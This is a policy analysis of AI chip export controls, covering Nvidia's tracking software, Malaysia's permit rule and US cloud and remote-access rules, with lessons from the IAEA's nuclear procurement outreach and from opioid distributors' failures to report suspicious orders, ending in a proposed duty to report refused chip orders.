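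On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show a processor's location for US government audits, Eastland writes. Nvidia did this before the law required it. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The announcement weakens the argument that tracking cannot work, but it doesn't oblige Nvidia to tell BIS what the software finds.

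### Malaysia's notice rule

Malaysia's trade ministry announced on 14 July 2025 that anyone who exports AI chips of US origin from Malaysia, or moves them through the country, needs a permit under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The rule took effect immediately. The ministry relied on a clause in the Act that covers goods not on Malaysia's own control list and requires people to give at least 30 days' notice if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse the goods. The ministry called the rule a way to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

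Thirty days is long enough for an official to visit the warehouse, ask the American government about the buyer and stop the shipment. American banks, by contrast, usually report after the money has moved. But the rule is weak because it relies mainly on the exporter. In the invented order, the exporter is the front company or its broker, who describes the servers as "adapter modules" and does not intend to give notice. The freight agent is more likely to comply, but only if he suspects what is in the crate. The duty does give him a good reason to ask, and an explanation for customers who complain about the delay.

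The ministry does not seem to have published how many notices it has received, so outsiders cannot tell whether smugglers have avoided Malaysia, labelled their shipments as something else or ignored the rule.

The notice also comes too late to show what entered the country. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could check each figure against the other. A data centre that declares 500 servers but uses enough power for 50 has either left most of them in their boxes or sent them elsewhere. An official could notice this mismatch without visiting the data centre, whereas the technician noticed it in person.

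### Cloud providers and foreign training runs

Renting chips involves no shipment that a freight agent could notice, so the cloud provider is the obvious company to ask. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers report certain foreign customers. Providers would have to report when they had "knowledge" of a transaction that could result in someone training a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious hacking. Knowledge included awareness that such a transaction was highly probable, which officials could infer if a provider had deliberately avoided learning the facts, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. The report would have to identify the customer and describe the training run. The duty would also extend to foreign resellers of American cloud services, according to JD Supra's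 *Deadline to Comment on Proposed Rules*.

The proposal would not have covered the invented order of 960 chips. It used the interim definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which applied only to models that required more than 10^26 operations and a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a customer would need around 100,000 of them. The proposal also applied only to American providers and resellers of American services, so a Singaporean company that owned its servers, as Megaspeed did, would have had no duty to report anything.

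The rule seems never to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a copy from March 2025, listed it as still proposed. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order, one of the rule's two bases, on his first day back in office. Trump himself had issued the other, a 2021 order about identifying foreign cloud customers.

The November 2026 rule covers some of the same cases, but its limit is much lower, equal to about 750 H100s, and it applies to data centres of any nationality. It relies on licences and customer checks, which BIS expects from data centres as well as exporters (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). A provider who checks a customer's ownership, finds a Chinese parent and refuses the business has complied. The customer can then go to a provider who checks less carefully, and BIS may never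 hear of the first attempt.

Data centres that already rented large amounts of computing power to restricted companies need a licence by 17 February 2027, or they "face future export restrictions". Applicants tell BIS who the customer is, so an application works much like a report. Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), warns that the rule contains contestable claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements. An operator might therefore fear that applying would amount to a confession, and decide not to apply. BIS could avoid this by promising not to punish past rentals that an operator discloses before the deadline.

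A court may also have to decide whether BIS can regulate rentals of computing capacity. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that the export rules didn't cover providing this capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, which suggests that it once doubted its own powers. A court that agreed with the earlier view could strike down this part of the rule, which would remove the pressure to come forward.

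### What nuclear suppliers passed on

Countries that wanted nuclear weapons faced much the same obstacles as Chinese AI developers do now, and used many of the same methods. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran the best-known procurement network. He bought parts for uranium centrifuges through front companies in Europe, Asia and the Gulf, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Several governments exposed the network in 2003 and 2004.

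By then some companies had begun to report suspicious customers voluntarily, which companies tend to do after a public embarrassment. Leybold, a German maker of vacuum equipment, had sold goods that ended up in the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Pakistan. After the scandal it adopted a charter in 1992 that put preventing proliferation ahead of profit, and its export staff later passed suspicious enquiries to the German authorities. The physicist David Albright presents the company as a model in *Peddling Peril* (2010).

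The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, set up a small unit in late 2004 to study covert nuclear trade. The agency asked companies, through its procurement outreach programme, to share enquiries that looked suspicious, including those they had refused. Participation was voluntary, and the agency approached companies with their governments' consent.

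A refused enquiry can contain a lot of useful information. The buyer has to specify the item and quantity, and usually gives a company name, an address and a supposed use. One enquiry for corrosion-resistant pressure gauges proves little. But if enquiries from the same address, under three company names, also cover special steel and vacuum pumps, an analyst can reasonably suspect a centrifuge plant. The quantities may suggest its size. The IAEA could compare this information with what the country had declared, then decide what questions to ask or where to send inspectors.

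No other official source held this information. Countries that have accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol report exports of equipment made specially for nuclear use. They don't have to report exports of general industrial goods such as ordinary pumps, or sales that never happened. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, fills part of this gap by having members tell each other when they refuse a licence for goods with both civil and nuclear uses. Other members then consult the one that refused before approving essentially the same sale. But a company that ignores a strange email never applies for a licence, so there is no official refusal to share.

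Several things limited the programme. Only a minority of governments took part, and some had reasons to keep good leads for their own spies and prosecutors. Companies feared people would learn that their products interested bomb-makers, or that they discussed customers with a UN agency. They gained nothing measurable in return, because the IAEA could not tell them what it had done with an enquiry. Their sales departments also received many odd emails, which were quicker to delete than to forward. Some governments, including Iran's, objected to the agency using information from outside its formal agreements. There seems to be no full public count of the enquiries, so their contribution is hard to judge.

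The prospects for chips are better than this record might suggest. The IAEA had to persuade makers of pumps, valves, metals and electronics in dozens of countries, and most of them had never heard of it. Only a handful of companies build most AI servers, nearly all with Nvidia's chips, and these companies already deal with BIS. A server maker could forward a refused order in minutes because the buyer has already filled in the paperwork.

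### What opioid distributors failed to report

For decades, American drug distributors had a legal duty to report suspicious orders, and many neglected it. A 1971 regulation requires every maker and distributor of controlled drugs to run a system that detects these orders and to report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a customer's normal pattern.

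The regulation did not expressly forbid distributors from shipping a suspicious order after reporting it, but the DEA told them in letters in 2006 and 2007 not to ship while the suspicion remained. In *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), a federal appeals court agreed. A distributor must report a suspicious order and then either refuse it or investigate and dispel the suspicion before shipping.

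The scale of the failure is clearest in small towns. In 2016, Eric Eyre reported in the *Charleston Gazette-Mail* that one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, had received nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills in two years, or more than 12,000 a day. Nationwide, distributors sent out 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012, according to DEA data that *The Washington Post* and the *Gazette-Mail*'s owner obtained through the courts.

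In Colorado, the distributor McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs between June 2008 and May 2013. It reported only 16 of them as suspicious, and all 16 came from a single episode involving one customer. The company had paid $13 million to settle similar allegations in 2008, and it settled again in 2017 for $150 million, which was less than a thousandth of its annual revenue.

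The court's account of Masters shows how a suspicious order can go unreported even when a company has a good detection system. The software stopped orders that exceeded a customer's usual amounts. Employees then sometimes deleted the order, or reduced it until it passed and shipped that amount, without reporting it. The DEA therefore could not see that the pharmacy had asked for more than usual. The same would happen if a server maker persuaded a suspicious customer to order 200 servers instead of 500 and did not report the original request.

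Distributors also worried about losing customers. New York's attorney general alleged in 2019 that the large distributors had warned pharmacies when they were close to their monthly limits and helped them time their orders to avoid an alarm. A pharmacy that one distributor cut off could usually open an account with another, so the first distributor lost the revenue without stopping the pharmacy's supply of pills.

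Opioid manufacturers had records of some sales further down the chain. They paid distributors rebates on certain sales, and the rebate claims named the pharmacies that bought the pills. In 2017 Mallinckrodt, a large maker of oxycodone, paid $35 million over its failure to report suspicious orders and agreed to use this data to look for them. Warranty claims, repair requests and software updates may give Nvidia similar clues about where its chips go, even when they reach the kind of "customers' customers' customer" that Jensen Huang blamed.

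### What the DEA did with its data

Some distributors sent the DEA long monthly lists of large orders they had already shipped. The lists protected the company, which could later claim to have told the authorities everything, but they were little help to agents, who had to find the dangerous orders after the pills had arrived. The DEA told distributors in 2007 that such lists did not satisfy the rule.

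The DEA handled the proper reports badly as well. Most went to its local offices, and the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the national database held reports from only eight companies. If a pharmacy bought from three distributors in three regions, each local office might receive one modest report, and nobody would put them together.

Manufacturers and distributors also had to report their sales of these drugs to the agency, usually every quarter, whether or not an order seemed suspicious. The figure of 76 billion pills comes from those records. The government therefore had the figures for Kermit for years. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office urged the DEA to analyse the data more actively.

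Meanwhile, the DEA raised its annual limit on oxycodone production by about 400 percent between 2002 and 2013, according to the inspector general. Distributors have cited this in their defence, and have also said that they were filling orders from licensed pharmacies for drugs that doctors had prescribed. Both points are true and explain why no single firm felt responsible, but they do not explain why only 16 of 1.6 million orders were reported.

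Enforcement weakened as the evidence accumulated. *The Washington Post* reported in 2016 that the DEA's immediate suspension orders against companies and pharmacies fell from 65 in fiscal 2011 to nine in 2014. Former officials blamed the agency's lawyers for demanding more and more proof. A 2016 law, which the industry had supported, then made such orders harder to justify.

Congress fixed some of this in 2018. Companies now report suspicious orders to one national database, and the maximum civil fine for an opioid company that fails to do so rose from $10,000 to $100,000 per violation. A distributor can also look up how many other distributors have recently supplied a customer with a drug, and how much, without seeing their names. This helps it notice a pharmacy that splits its orders among several distributors.

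The three largest drug distributors agreed in 2021 to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to settle claims by states and local governments, and to submit to much stricter monitoring. Some of them, which had previously reported almost nothing, then began refusing orders they should have filled, because the penalties had made missing a suspicious order more expensive than blocking a legitimate one. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that pharmacies were having trouble getting controlled drugs for patients with legitimate prescriptions, and that distributors often would not explain why they had blocked an order.

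### A reporting duty for chip orders

Pharmacies order every week for years, so a drug distributor can compare each order with earlier ones. A front company buying chips may order only once, so BIS can't rely on a test of what is unusual for the customer. It would do better with signs that don't depend on past orders, such as the age of the company, the source of the money and the power supply at the delivery address.

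The most valuable change would be to require a report when a seller refuses an order because it cannot resolve a red flag. Suppose a front company approaches five sellers in turn, each with an 80 percent chance of recognising it. If the sellers decide independently and tell nobody, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent, so the front company has about a 67 percent chance of getting its servers. If the first seller to refuse had to tell BIS within a day, and BIS warned the others before they shipped, the front company would succeed only if the first seller failed to recognise it, a 20 percent chance. The real difference would be smaller, because a convincing front company is likely to fool several sellers for the same reasons and BIS would not always warn the others in time.

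A warning could ruin an honest start-up, as the blocked pharmacies show. BIS could limit the damage by asking other sellers to check a specific point, such as whether the data centre exists, and by giving the buyer a way to clear its name. It could also copy the DEA's later tool and let a seller see how many chips a customer had ordered from other suppliers, without naming them. This would require order data from every large seller, well beyond the monthly reports BIS now receives.

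The expected fine has to exceed what a seller earns by staying silent. If the server maker expected a 10 percent profit on the invented order, it would make $20 million. BIS could fine it up to $400 million for an export breach of that size, so the seller would have to expect at least a 5 percent chance of the maximum fine before reporting made more financial sense than silence. In practice the fines are smaller. If the fine were $100 million, the chance would have to be 20 percent, and few sellers would estimate it that high while BIS's agents already have more cases than they can handle. But raising the fine for every missed report would lead sellers to file too many reports, as banks do. BIS could instead reserve large fines for sellers that concealed an order and treat honest mistakes leniently.

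The reports would help only if BIS read them. BIS could use them without opening a criminal case for each one. An analyst who saw four refused orders from the same address could propose the address for the Entity List, or send an officer to the data centre before anyone shipped a server. BIS could also publish how many reports it received and acted on, which the DEA did not do for decades.

A duty to report would also put a firm's employees in a stronger position to blow the whistle. At present, if a server maker drops a suspicious order, the salesperson has seen nothing unlawful. If the law required a report and her manager told her to delete the order instead, she would have evidence of a breach by an American company that can pay a fine, and she would not have to prove that any chip had reached China.
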